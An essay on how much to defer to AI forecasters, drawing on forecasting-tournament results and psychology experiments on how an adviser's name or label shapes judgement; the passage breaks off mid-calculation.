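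Ngo proposed deferring to a person's whole worldview instead of taking their credences question by question. Forecasts and recommendations depend on each other, so someone who copies an expert's answer to one question while ignoring the related answers can end up with a plan that makes sense to nobody. He suggested correcting Yudkowsky's worldview for overconfidence and then giving it a large share of influence over one's decisions.

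Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the probabilities mattered so little. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, work to prevent extinction from engineered diseases matters in only one world in 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, the same work loses less than half its value. Ngo answered with an example about funding an organisation whose value depends on whether Yudkowsky's main claims are true. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of them and everyone else is 10% sure. A funder who halves Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence and gives it 30% of the weight gets 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10, or about 0.2, which is only twice the 0.1 she would use if she ignored him. Shah thought this was a strange way to compare charities, because by the same reasoning hardly any project could be more than ten times as valuable as another.

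Ngo and Shah eventually found a version they both considered reasonable. In it, a decision-maker picks a panel of people, gives each a weight and divides her resources among the policies they recommend. Ideally, Ngo would base the weights on how well each person's past advice would have worked out. Shah agreed that this would be the best measure if anyone could apply it, and gave rough scores to three ways of judging an expert.

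| What to judge an expert by | Ease of evaluation | Link with expected future impact |
|---|---|---|
| Stated beliefs and credences | 5/10 | 3/10 |
| Coherence of worldview | 3/10 | 2/10 |
| Likely results of past advice | 1/10 | 7/10 |

Ngo rated the link 5/10 for coherence and only 2/10 for calibrated credences. Ngo's and Shah's scores were both guesses. Shah argued for a low coherence score because nearly everyone considered an expert is already coherent, so coherence does little to distinguish between them, and because a coherent view can easily be wrong.

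A funder can use Ngo's scheme to divide money between worldviews. The scheme is much less useful to someone who wants to know when AGI will arrive, because weighting one worldview's forecast at 30% and another's at 70% turns those shares back into credences. That person needs to know whether to treat Yudkowsky's 95% as 95%, 60% or 20%. A long list of graded predictions would show how often he is right when he is that confident, but nobody in the dispute had one.

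### Larsen's test for superforecasters

Superforecasters have long records of graded predictions. In 2026 Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, still argued that their views on AI should barely change anyone's mind.

Larsen gave four grounds for deferring to somebody:

- They have a visibly good track record in the relevant domain. He means the literal domain, because people who are excellent in their own field often hold crazy views outside it.
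- They come from a group that strict selection has filtered for true beliefs about the domain. Mathematicians qualify, because other people can verify mathematics. Philosophers and sociologists qualify much less.
- They consistently make correct arguments that change your mind. You can then trust their conclusions even where you can't follow every step.
- They are much smarter than you and probably honest. He admits this one has exceptions, since many of the smartest people a few centuries ago were superstitious.

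He thinks superforecasters fail every test on AI. They have repeatedly underestimated progress on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems for AI systems. Becoming a superforecaster is also far less selective than becoming a mathematician. The few superforecasters he had talked to seemed sensible but knew little about AI, and they mostly argued from base rates, such as how rarely new technology has caused extinction. As for general intelligence, he would defer to them no more than to someone with a perfect score on a university entrance test.

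Several people with forecasting experience agreed with him. One guessed that 30–60% of people working full-time on AI safety could become superforecasters if they bothered to make enough predictions. He thought superforecasters' advantage depends on the type of question. Choosing the best chess move is a kind of forecasting, but everyone would ask a chess player rather than a superforecaster. Geopolitics is near the other extreme, and he was unsure where long-term AI forecasts belong. A former Metaculus employee said that many superforecasters he had questioned about AI risk hadn't heard the main arguments and weren't interested in them. However, these are impressions from people who already thought the superforecasters were wrong, and someone pointed out to the former employee that the superforecasters might understand the arguments and simply disagree.

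Larsen's most careful critic accepted that the benchmark results should count against superforecasters but asked how much. Forecasting the effects of AI also requires judging regulation and how quickly businesses adopt new tools, and nobody has a verified record on all of these. The critic named a few people, including Larsen and Kokotajlo, who had been more right than the superforecasters, but doubted that this was reason to give much more weight to all their other beliefs. Picking out successful forecasters afterwards also makes luck look like skill. If 200 people publish forecasts and one in twenty would be right by chance, about ten will look prescient.

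The critic also objected that Larsen's case is "somewhat circular", because he dismisses superforecasters for reasoning badly about AI but takes his standard for good reasoning from the views they dispute. Larsen admitted that he was using his own views to dismiss theirs but denied that this was circular. He argued that it is legitimate to decide whom to defer to by whether their arguments are correct, and that he can only judge that with his own understanding. He doesn't object to using base rates, but he thinks superforecasters choose the wrong one, because he sees advanced AI as more like the arrival of a new species than like an ordinary technology.

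Larsen is entitled to reason this way, just as a doctor can stop trusting a colleague who keeps making elementary mistakes. But his reasoning doesn't much help a reader who can't yet judge the new-species comparison. If she accepts the comparison because Larsen does, she is relying on his judgment about whether to trust superforecasters. The same method can also support very different views. One forum commenter believes that the participants in a large forecasting tournament overestimated the risk of extinction from nuclear war by six or seven orders of magnitude, and concluded that their AI estimates also deserve little trust. Of Larsen's four grounds, only the track record can be checked by someone with no opinion on AI.

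### What the tournament measured

The best data on this come from a forecasting tournament held in 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 superforecasters and experts spent four months forecasting catastrophic risks. They deliberated in four stages and were rewarded for accuracy and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, on subjects from AI benchmarks to hydrogen prices.

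The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports a statistically insignificant gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the best and worst groups of participants. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at roughly the 3rd percentile.

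The experts did better at forecasting AI. Large language models beat expectations on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts), and in July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability each group gave these outcomes.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
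|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Experts gave these outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Both groups may have continued to underestimate AI progress since then, because by the time the institute's spring 2026 survey closed, AI had already roughly reached the level on software tasks that they forecast for the end of that year.

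Larsen's critic had asked for somebody to work through the mathematics of how far to update, and these figures allow a rough attempt. A reader might start out thinking that the experts' and the superforecasters' pictures of AI progress are equally likely to be right. If the four results were independent, she would multiply their ratios and get odds of about 65 to 1 for the experts, or a probability of about 98%. But the results are far from independent, since they all reflect the same rapid improvement in AI systems. If she treats them as a single surprise, a ratio of about 2.5 is more reasonable, which gives the experts' picture a probability of 71%. The right answer is presumably somewhere between these two probabilities.

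The AI results may still overstate the experts' skill, because experts also expected fast progress in climate technology and were wrong. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Different experts may have answered the climate and AI questions, but we still can't tell from the AI results whether the AI experts understood AI better or were just more inclined to expect fast technological progress.

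The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and updated the grading in July 2026. Most forecasters do less than that, but the project had to decide for itself which details count as predictions and how close a prediction must be to count as correct. The scenario was also only fifteen months old in July, so its most dramatic events were still in the future.

### From benchmarks to extinction

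A reader who decides that the experts are better at forecasting AI progress may then want to adopt their view of the danger. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares the tournament's estimates of human extinction by 2100 with the 16% given by Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk. Ord's figure is 16 times the superforecasters' and 2.5 times the experts', so the two groups estimated the risk from all causes at about 1% and 6%, with AI contributing the most.

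If the reader gives the two groups equal weight, her estimate is 3.5%. If she weights them by their benchmark results, it rises to 4.6% with 71% on the experts and to 5.9% with 98%. Her estimate stays below 6% even on the generous assumption that skill at predicting benchmarks carries over completely to predicting extinction. Alexander himself had put the risk from AI alone at 33%, and Yudkowsky's figure is far higher. She might argue that both groups would have given higher estimates had they known how fast AI would improve. That could well be true, but she would have to assess that argument about AI on its merits, because neither group's track record can settle it.

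The assumption that accuracy carries over completely also has little support. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-run accuracy with their views on long-term risks and found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant. Selecting the most accurate quarter of participants would therefore not consistently raise or lower the risk estimates a reader gets. The accuracy scores covered all 38 questions, so they don't rule out a connection between risk estimates and skill on AI questions in particular. Even a strong correlation would have shown what accurate participants believe about 2100 without showing that they are right.

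The scores may also reward forecasters for simply expecting little change. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't outperform trend extrapolation. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. Expecting little change works well on such questions. But people who disagree about AI risk disagree about whether AI will break with the past, so we can't tell who is right from a good score earned by expecting continuity.

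Larsen's insistence on a track record in the literal domain being forecast also creates a problem for his own side. If success in forecasting geopolitics doesn't transfer to AI benchmarks, he needs a reason why success in forecasting benchmarks should transfer to human extinction, which also depends on what goals AI systems will have, how people respond and whether safeguards work. Accurate benchmark forecasts are more relevant to AI timelines, since someone who keeps underestimating each step of progress will probably predict later milestones too late. Even there, they support only a modest shift towards the forecasters who expected faster progress, and they don't show which of those forecasters' dates is right.

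Superforecasters also may not share a single view of AI that others can accept or reject. A member of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, says the group has been more inclined to expect transformative change from AI than the superforecasters in the institute's tournament.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if not, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is very weak evidence.

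## Experiments on how a name or label changes judgement

When neither arguments nor track records show which AI forecaster to trust, people may rely on a familiar name. To measure the influence of names, researchers give everyone the same forecast, manuscript or message, choose at random which name each person sees on it, and compare the groups' judgements. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in other respects, so if their judgements differ by more than chance would explain, the name is responsible. This difference is called a *source effect*.

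Nobody appears to have published an experiment on how a forecaster's name affects people's judgement of AI timelines, though one would be easy to design. Three groups could read the reasoning behind the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues, one with Kokotajlo's name on it, one with an unknown student's and one with no name. Each person would give a date for AGI before and after reading. The available evidence comes from stock prices, peer review and political messages, and some of it may not apply to AI forecasts.

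### Measuring how far advice moves people

In the usual experiment on advice, a participant makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final answer. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance to the adviser's estimate that the participant covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a reader expects AGI in 2045, sees a forecast of 2030 and changes her answer to 2039. She has moved 6 of the 15 years between her first answer and the forecast, so the weight she gave the forecast is 6 ÷ 15, or 0.4. The weight would be 0 if she had stayed at 2045 and 1 if she had adopted 2030.

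The measure is negative for anyone who moves away from the advice, and it can be enormous for anyone who starts very close to it. A reader who first estimates 2031, sees a forecast of 2030 and then changes to 2036 scores −5, which cancels out ten people who each moved halfway to the advice. Some researchers ignore the direction of movement, which turns −5 into 5, and others set negative scores to zero. These choices can change an experiment's apparent result.

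### The same stock forecast from different sources

Stock prices are probably the closest subject to AI timelines that researchers have used, because participants have to forecast an uncertain quantity and can't look up the answer. In *The relative influence of advice from human experts and statistical methods*, Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) gave two groups identical stock forecasts, telling one group that they came from a human expert and the other that they came from a statistical method. People preferred the supposed expert's forecasts, although they knew nothing about the expert or the method.

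*Evaluating expert advice in forecasting* (Önkal, Gönül and colleagues, 2017) compared advisers of different status. In one experiment, 93 business students in Turkey forecast the following week's price for 12 real but unnamed stocks, saw an adviser's forecast and could then revise their own. Some read that the adviser was a well-known financial analyst with extensive knowledge of the subject, some read that the adviser was a taxi driver, and some read nothing about the adviser. Everyone received the same advice, without any reasons for it.

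The students moved 47% of the way towards the analyst's forecast, 24% towards the taxi driver's and 40% towards the unlabelled one. If the reader who began at 2045 responded like this to a forecast of 2030, she would end up at about 2038 with the analyst's label and 2041 with the taxi driver's. But students did not move significantly further for the analyst than for the unlabelled source, so the analyst's title may have added nothing. Most of the gap between the analyst and the taxi driver came from students discounting the taxi driver, though the difference between the taxi driver and the unlabelled source narrowly missed significance. Önkal and colleagues suggest that people presume advice is sound until something makes them doubt it.

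They also tested, with another 107 students, what happens when people can see how accurate an adviser has been. Two groups saw 12 of the adviser's past forecasts beside the actual prices. The forecasts were wrong by about 3% on average for one group and about 15% for the other. A control group saw only the prices. All three groups then received the same new advice. The students who had seen the accurate forecasts moved 42% of the way towards it, while the other two groups each moved 18%.

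This result depends partly on the measure. If one ignores the direction of each revision, the figures become 44%, 42% and 39%, and the differences are no longer significant. The two measures differ because some students moved away from the advice, and those with no reason to trust it did so much more. The size of the revisions is better evidence that accuracy mattered. Students who had seen accurate forecasts changed their first estimates by 4.4% on average, against 2.9% and 2.8% in the other groups.

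Two further experiments gave the adviser both a label and a track record. One used 65 students and the other 82 professionals who regularly give or receive financial advice. The table shows how far each group moved towards the advice.

| Adviser | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst, accurate record | 46% | 45% |
| Analyst, inaccurate record | 15% | 36% |
| Taxi driver, accurate record | 31% | 34% |
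| Taxi driver, inaccurate record | 16% | 25% |

The students mostly followed the advisers' records. They gave an analyst who had forecast badly no more weight than a taxi driver who had also forecast badly. The professionals considered the record too, but they moved about as far towards the inaccurate analyst as towards the accurate taxi driver. On average, they moved 9 points further towards an adviser with an accurate record and 11 points further towards one with the analyst's title. Önkal and colleagues think the professionals may have noticed status more because they were sensitive to their own status.

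Each combination had only 15 to 21 people, and the percentages leave out revisions that moved away from the advice or went beyond it, which made up more than a quarter of the professionals' answers. The exact figures are therefore unreliable, but they offer no evidence that working in a field keeps people from being impressed by titles. If the pattern holds for AI, researchers in the field could be swayed by a famous forecaster's name at least as much as outsiders are.

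The students had also seen twelve clear results just before they needed them, an advantage that readers of AI forecasts lack. Someone reading a forecast for 2050 is more like the students who saw only a label. Önkal and colleagues describe earlier research in which an adviser's confidence influenced people more than the adviser's accuracy did, but accuracy mattered more once people had feedback on it. Nobody can yet give feedback on forecasts of AGI, so a confident forecaster may keep this extra influence for a long time.

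Labels also matter when the supposed forecaster is an AI system. In August 2024, 1,800 American investors read the same prediction that the S&P 500 index would return 5% over the next year. The prediction came with a sentence about the economy and was attributed to analysts at the bank Goldman Sachs, to analysts there using AI, or to an AI model alone. Investors responded less to the forecast when AI was involved, apparently because they found it less credible. In a follow-up, 600 people read the forecast and used it to make their own before learning its source. Learning that AI had produced it made them find it less credible.

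### One manuscript, two names

Someone who sees a stock forecast without reasons can judge it by little except its source. Reviewers of an academic paper can read the whole argument and are supposed to judge it on its merits, but a name can still strongly affect their judgement.

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested how an author's name affects reviewers' judgement of a paper. It used a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, his former doctoral student. Smith had 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42, according to an account of the experiment in *Pandora's Box*. Because the two had written the paper together, the experimenters could show either name without inventing an author. They invited 3,299 researchers to review it for a journal, and 534 sent in reports.

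The team's conference abstract, *Association Between Author Prominence and Peer Reviewers’ Willingness to Review*, describes how the researchers separated the decision to review from the review itself. Among people who replied, 38.5% agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Because people attracted by Smith's name might also have been more generous reviewers, the researchers compared reviewers who had all accepted an invitation with no name on it, and who saw a name, if any, only on the manuscript.

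Among these reviewers, 23% recommended rejecting the paper when it carried Smith's name, 48% when it was anonymous, and 65% when it carried Inoua's name. Smith's version also received more than ten times as many recommendations to accept as the anonymous one. Each group contained only about a hundred reviewers, but differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

Some of this could be reasonable, because a Nobel laureate is less likely to have made a mistake that the reviewer would miss. That explains the effect of Smith's name better than that of Inoua's. A reviewer with an anonymous finance paper should already assume that its author probably isn't a Nobel laureate, so she learns little from seeing an unfamiliar name. Yet Inoua's name raised the rejection rate by 17 points. He may have been less established than the journal's usual authors, which would justify part of the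 increase, but 17 points seems too much.

The experiment shows that experts who have read the same complete argument can reach very different verdicts because of the author's name. It doesn't show which group of reviewers was right, because there was no independent measure of the paper's quality. Smith's name may have made reviewers too lenient, or the other reviewers may have been too harsh.

### Giving good advice too little weight

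Most research on advice finds that people give another person's opinion too little weight compared with their own. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) called this *egocentric discounting* in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*. According to *Context of advice*, theirs is one of the studies where researchers could work out the ideal weight, and participants gave the advice less weight than that.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, participants moved 39% of the way towards the advice. The usual benchmark is 50%, because two equally accurate people who make independent errors will usually do better by averaging their estimates.

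A more accurate adviser deserves more than 50%. Suppose that the two people's errors are independent and that neither tends to guess too early or too late. Set the reader's average squared error at 1 and the adviser's at *v*. If the reader gives the advice a weight of *w*, the average squared error of her final answer is:

(1 − *w*)² + *vw*²

This is smallest when *w* = 1 ÷ (1 + *v*). In Bailey and colleagues' analysis, people moved 48% of the way towards advisers whose descriptions suggested high quality. The table compares that weight, 0.48, with the best value of *w*.

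| Adviser's squared error | Best weight | Reader's error at best weight | Reader's error at 48% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.80 | 1.19 |

A reader who gives 48% weight to a very accurate adviser still reduces her error below the 1 she would have had alone, but by less than she could have. If the adviser has an expert's title but is much less accurate than she is, the same weight leaves her with a larger error than if she had never seen the advice.

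The label has a smaller effect in this analysis than in the experiment with Smith and Inoua. People moved 48% of the way towards advisers whose descriptions suggested high quality, 37% towards those described neutrally and 32% towards those whose descriptions suggested low quality. Bailey and colleagues treat the last two figures as no different, although one of their statistical models did find a difference. When they added estimates of the results of studies that may have gone unpublished, the high-quality figure fell to 41% and the neutral one to 36%, a gap of only 5 percentage points.

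The tendency to discount advice seems to depend on the kind of question, so it may not extend to AI timelines. When people had only neutral information about the adviser, they moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer, such as the distance between two cities. They moved 55% of the way on subjective or uncertain questions, including stock forecasts. The arrival date of AGI is highly uncertain, so readers may lean on other people's AI forecasts more than the overall average of 39% suggests.

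Distrust can't fully explain why people discount advice. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) asked 89 people to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. Participants gave an answer and their confidence in it, saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence, and then decided again. They worked with seven advisers, including one more accurate than they were and one less accurate. The researchers calculated the best possible use of the information on every trial.

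Participants relied more on better advisers, but still too little, and they lost the most accuracy when the adviser was good. The same thing happened in a second experiment, where the researchers told participants how accurate they and the adviser were. The advisers had no fame, motives or personal relationship with the participants, so Zonca and colleagues attribute much of the problem to difficulty in combining information. A reader who knows that a forecaster is better than she is may still give the forecast too little weight.

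*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes two other possible reasons why people discount advice. They may stay too close to the first number they thought of, or they may favour their own estimate because they know the reasons for it and can't see the adviser's. If the second explanation is right, people should discount advice less when the adviser explains the forecast, as AI forecasters usually do.

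### Labels that changed little

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on complete arguments. The researchers gave 1,601 Americans a message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but some participants were told the author was an expert AI model, some were told it was a human policy expert, and some were told nothing about the author. Around nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it.

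The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no significant difference. Support rose about 1 point less among people who saw the AI label than among those who saw the human label. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more, so the experiment could have missed an effect as large as 30% of the average shift. When the researchers excluded people who hadn't believed the label, the gap grew to 1.82 points, just short of significance. The difference between the AI label and no label was almost exactly zero.

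Gallegos and colleagues suggest that logical, evidence-based writing may persuade people whoever they think wrote it. They also chose subjects on which few people have firm opinions, to make persuasion easier. The experiment provides less evidence about fame, because its labels described an expert human and an expert machine, and neither named a real person. That is quite different from comparing Kokotajlo with an unknown student.

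*Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) describes an experiment that varied the stated expertise of a conversation partner. Participants discussed a false or unsupported political belief with ChatGPT for five minutes or five rounds. Goel told each participant that they were talking to a human expert, ChatGPT or a layperson. Across all three groups, people became less certain of most of the beliefs tested, and 29% reversed their position.

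Goel concludes that ChatGPT's persuasiveness did not come from people seeing it as an especially trustworthy source. But she reports that people changed their beliefs more when they thought they were talking to a human expert. Her experiment is therefore evidence that content can persuade without a prestigious source and that an expert label helps. Both experiments used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and people may react differently to AI labels now.

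### Why the results differ

Names can affect people's judgement even when they see the full argument. The reviewers in Huber's experiment had a whole paper to read and were the most affected of all. In Goel's experiment, an expert label still made a difference to people who could question the speaker and hear the answers. On their own, the results for stock forecasts and policy messages are consistent with names mattering when people see only a number and no longer mattering when they see the full argument.

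The investor experiment tested this explanation more directly than the other experiments did, because it also varied how much information came with the forecast. Some people saw a basic version, while others saw earnings estimates or a fuller package with charts. The extra information did not change the effect of the source. This is only moderate evidence, though, because a few charts are much less than a complete argument.

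The difference in status between the labels seems to explain more. Gallegos's labels both described experts and had similar effects. Students treated an analyst very differently from a taxi driver, as reviewers did a Nobel laureate and a researcher with 42 citations. People also seem to presume that an unlabelled source is competent, which would explain why an ordinary expert label added so little to the stock forecasts and policy messages. Smith's name was an exception, perhaps because reviewers wouldn't normally assume that an author was nearly as distinguished as a Nobel laureate.

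The difference in task may also help explain why trained reviewers were more affected than members of the public, though none of these experiments tested this. People who say whether they support a policy are reporting their own opinion, and they may feel that no author can know it better than they do. Reviewers have to decide whether a paper is good enough without a clear standard, and they may have missed something, so they have a reason to look at the name.

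On this view, a long essay by a famous AI forecaster is more like the finance paper than the policy message, because the arguments are difficult, readers know they may have missed an error, and forecasters range from famous to unknown. A headline that gives only a name and a date is more like the stock advice. It would be surprising if names had no effect in either case, but the effect could be anywhere from a few points to the large differences among the reviewers.

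### Rejecting a claim because of its source

A name or label can also count against a claim. The taxi driver label seems to have reduced a forecast's influence, Inoua's name made reviewers harsher, and the mention of AI made investors more sceptical. Readers may likewise give a good argument about AI less credit if its writer is unknown.

An adviser can also lose a good reputation after a few bad results, according to earlier work by Yaniv and Kleinberger that Önkal's team cites. In the stock experiment, however, students who had seen poor forecasts gave the adviser no less weight than students who had seen none. This may be because the adviser had no reputation to lose. A prominent AI forecaster has one, so a few embarrassing predictions could do more damage to him than to an obscure forecaster with the same record.

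The forum commenter used "anti-deference" to Gary Marcus to mean moving in the opposite direction from him, which is different from giving him less weight. Experiments on advice are poorly suited to detecting this because, as Bailey and colleagues point out, researchers typically record movement away from advice as zero. A participant who reacts against an adviser therefore looks like one who ignored the advice. People can also move away from advice for reasons other than dislike of the source. In the stock experiment, students who knew nothing about the adviser moved away nearly as much as those who had seen the adviser fail, so dislike can't explain most of the movement. The investor experiment has stronger evidence of a reaction against the source. Its average participant moved away from forecasts that involved AI, although women tended to move towards them.

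A reader who hears a critic say AGI is distant should move away from his view, and become more confident that AGI is near, only if she thinks he is more likely to say this when AGI is near than when it is not, which is true of hardly any critic. For example, if he would say it 60% of the time when AGI is near and 30% of the time when it is not, his statement should double her odds that AGI is near, raising a credence of 50% to 67%.

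A reader can have a better reason for becoming more confident after hearing a critic. If a capable critic has looked hard for objections and offers only weak ones, there may be no strong ones to find. But the reader can draw that conclusion only if she judges the objections herself and respects the critic's ability rather than dismissing him.

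## What people say influenced them, compared with what did

A reviewer who rejected the finance paper when it carried Inoua's name would probably have said the paper was weak, and probably have believed it. Some people who defer hide it, while others don't realise they have done it. To find out how often people defer unknowingly, researchers have to measure how much a source changed people's judgement and ask those people what influenced them. Psychologists and economists have done this with welfare policies, student votes and statements about economics, but nobody appears to have done it with AI forecasts.

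### Where explanations come from

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. They borrowed an example from the psychologist George Miller, in which a person is aware of the result of a mental process but not of the process itself. If you ask someone for her mother's maiden name, she answers immediately, but if you ask how she came up with it, she can only say that it came to her.

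People find it easy to explain why they like someone or why they took a job. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people form these explanations by looking for a plausible cause of the judgement, not by observing how they made it. The explanations are right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. Nisbett and Wilson therefore expected accurate reports when the real influence is easy to notice and seems a likely cause, and inaccurate ones otherwise.

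An argument about computing power seems a very plausible reason to expect AGI by 2035, while the fame of the person making it seems a poor one. On this theory, a reader will tend to say the argument influenced her, whichever of the two actually did.

Much of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence came from experiments that changed people's behaviour but not how they described themselves. In one, participants agreed to take a second series of electric shocks, some because the research was important and others for little more than the experimenter's curiosity. Those with the poor reason apparently convinced themselves that the shocks weren't so bad, since they reacted less physically and learned faster, but they didn't report significantly less pain. Nisbett and Wilson asked the researchers who ran this and similar studies how closely participants' reports had matched their behaviour. Only three still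 had the data and could provide the correlations, which were all close to zero.

An experiment by Bem and McConnell, which Nisbett and Wilson also describe, is more relevant to forecasts. Participants wrote essays against their own opinions, and those who believed they had freely chosen to do so moved towards the view they had argued for. Bem and McConnell then asked everyone what they had thought a week earlier. The control group remembered correctly, but those who had changed their minds said they had held their new opinion all along.

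Someone whose AGI forecast moved from 2045 to 2036 over a year of listening to one researcher could likewise come to believe she had always expected it in the 2030s. If she doesn't remember changing her forecast, she won't look for what led her to change it.

### The party's position and the policy's content

In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Cohen measured how much a political party influenced people and how aware they were of that influence. In his first experiment, 48 liberal and 31 conservative students with strong feelings about welfare read a made-up newspaper report about a proposed state policy. One version of the policy was at least as generous as any real programme and offered a family with one child almost $800 a month, full medical insurance, food stamps and college tuition. The other was at least as harsh as any real programme and offered $250 a month, no food stamps and a lifetime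 limit of eighteen months. The report also claimed either that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the policy, or the reverse.

Students rated their support from 1 to 7. Liberals averaged 5.46 when Democrats backed the policy and 3.15 when Democrats opposed it. Conservatives averaged 5.49 when Republicans backed it and 2.69 when Republicans opposed it. Neither group showed an overall preference for the generous policy or the harsh one.

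Cohen also asked the students to rate, again from 1 to 7, how much various factors had contributed to their attitude. On average, they rated their own philosophy of government 5.88 and the details of the proposal 5.71. They rated "what the typical Democrat or Republican believes" only 3.25, about the same as their personal experience with people on welfare.

The students could tell the two policies apart. In a second experiment with 54 liberals, those who saw no party position rated the generous policy 4.75 on average and the harsh one 3.31. Those told that Democrats backed the harsh policy and Republicans the generous one rated the harsh policy 5.00 and the generous one 3.20. Students who said they knew a lot about welfare followed their party as much as the rest did.

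Embarrassment could explain why students denied following their party, so Cohen ran another version in which 29 liberals sealed their unsigned answers in envelopes and put them in a box. He also removed some quotations from politicians, so students saw the party's position but none of its arguments. Support for the generous policy still fell from 5.20 to 4.07 when students read that Democrats opposed it, and they still said their party had little influence on their opinion.

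Cohen's figures suggest that people may have had some awareness of their party's influence, although he concluded that they were blind to it. In all four of his comparisons, students who had seen the party's position rated its influence higher than students who hadn't, by 3.46 to 2.91, 3.43 to 2.87, 3.36 to 2.85 and 3.69 to 3.17. None of these differences was significant and the experiments were small, but all four differences were about half a point in the same direction. Even if they are real, they are modest given that the party's position could reverse which policy people preferred.

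Cohen's last experiment helps explain how people can be sincere and still be wrong about what influenced them. He gave 49 liberals a report on a job-training programme and told some of them that Democrats opposed it. Average support was 4.97 without this information and 3.67 with it. When students could write to a policy institute, 76% of those who hadn't seen the party's position wrote in favour of the programme, while 71% of those who had seen it wrote against the programme.

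Students who knew the party's position listed as many thoughts about the programme and remembered as many details as the others, so they don't seem to have followed the party out of laziness. But in their letters, 54% of them described the programme as mostly harsh, compared with 16% of the students who hadn't seen the party's position. Many who knew the position pictured the programme forcing people into menial work, while the others tended to picture it helping poor people support themselves. A student who said she opposed the programme because it pushed people into menial jobs was correctly reporting what she had thought, but she didn't realise that she might have thought something else if Democrats had supported it.

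Students who knew the party's position even rated the programme's details as a greater influence on their views than the other students did (6.00 against 5.19). They recognised the party's influence on other people much more readily than on themselves, as the table shows.

| Factor | Own attitude | Average Democrat's | Average Republican's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of party lawmakers | 3.43 | 5.24 | 5.61 |
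| Details of the programme | 5.58 | 5.02 | 4.78 |
| Experience with people on welfare | 3.47 | 2.98 | 2.39 |

Parties don't always have this much influence. The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes a newer study in which Ryan McKay and a colleague found that people relied less on their party when they had clear information about a policy. Encouraging them to think harder made no measurable difference. Cohen tested only undergraduates, and because he always changed both parties' positions together, some may have been reacting against the other party rather than following their own.

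A forecaster's name can work similarly to a party label, though the two aren't the same. Many readers associate Kokotajlo with one side of a dispute about AI and Gary Marcus with the other. Such a reader may interpret an ambiguous trend differently depending on which of them presents it, then give her interpretation as the reason for her forecast.

### Judging oneself and judging others

Pronin, Berger and Molouki (2007), in *Alone in a Crowd of Sheep*, tried to explain why people see more conformity in others than in themselves. They first asked 44 Princeton students to compare themselves with the average student on 16 kinds of influence, such as the media's effect on political views. The students' average rating was 3.69, where 4 meant "the same amount". The difference was small but statistically significant.

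The difference was larger when the researchers asked 40 students about a specific purchase, the iPod, then a fashionable music player. Owners rated how much social influence had affected their purchase at an average of 3.30 on a nine-point scale, where 5 meant the same as the average student. Half of them had first read that social influence is good because it helps people connect. That half still averaged only 3.50, so embarrassment is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

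In the third experiment, 44 students voted on 18 proposals about university policy after reading whether a panel of fellow students supported each one. The researchers had made up the panel's positions. Students agreed with the panel on an average of 10.55 proposals, compared with the 9 expected by chance. Each student then saw her own voting record and a second record that she believed was another participant's, and rated how much the panel had influenced each. The second record was a scrambled version of her own that agreed with the panel equally often. Students rated the panel's influence on themselves at 3.07 out of 7 and its influence on the other person at 3.61.

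The panel's actual influence was fairly small. A student who ignores a randomly chosen position will agree with it half the time, and one who follows it will always agree. If students followed the panel on a share *f* of the proposals and ignored it on the rest, then:

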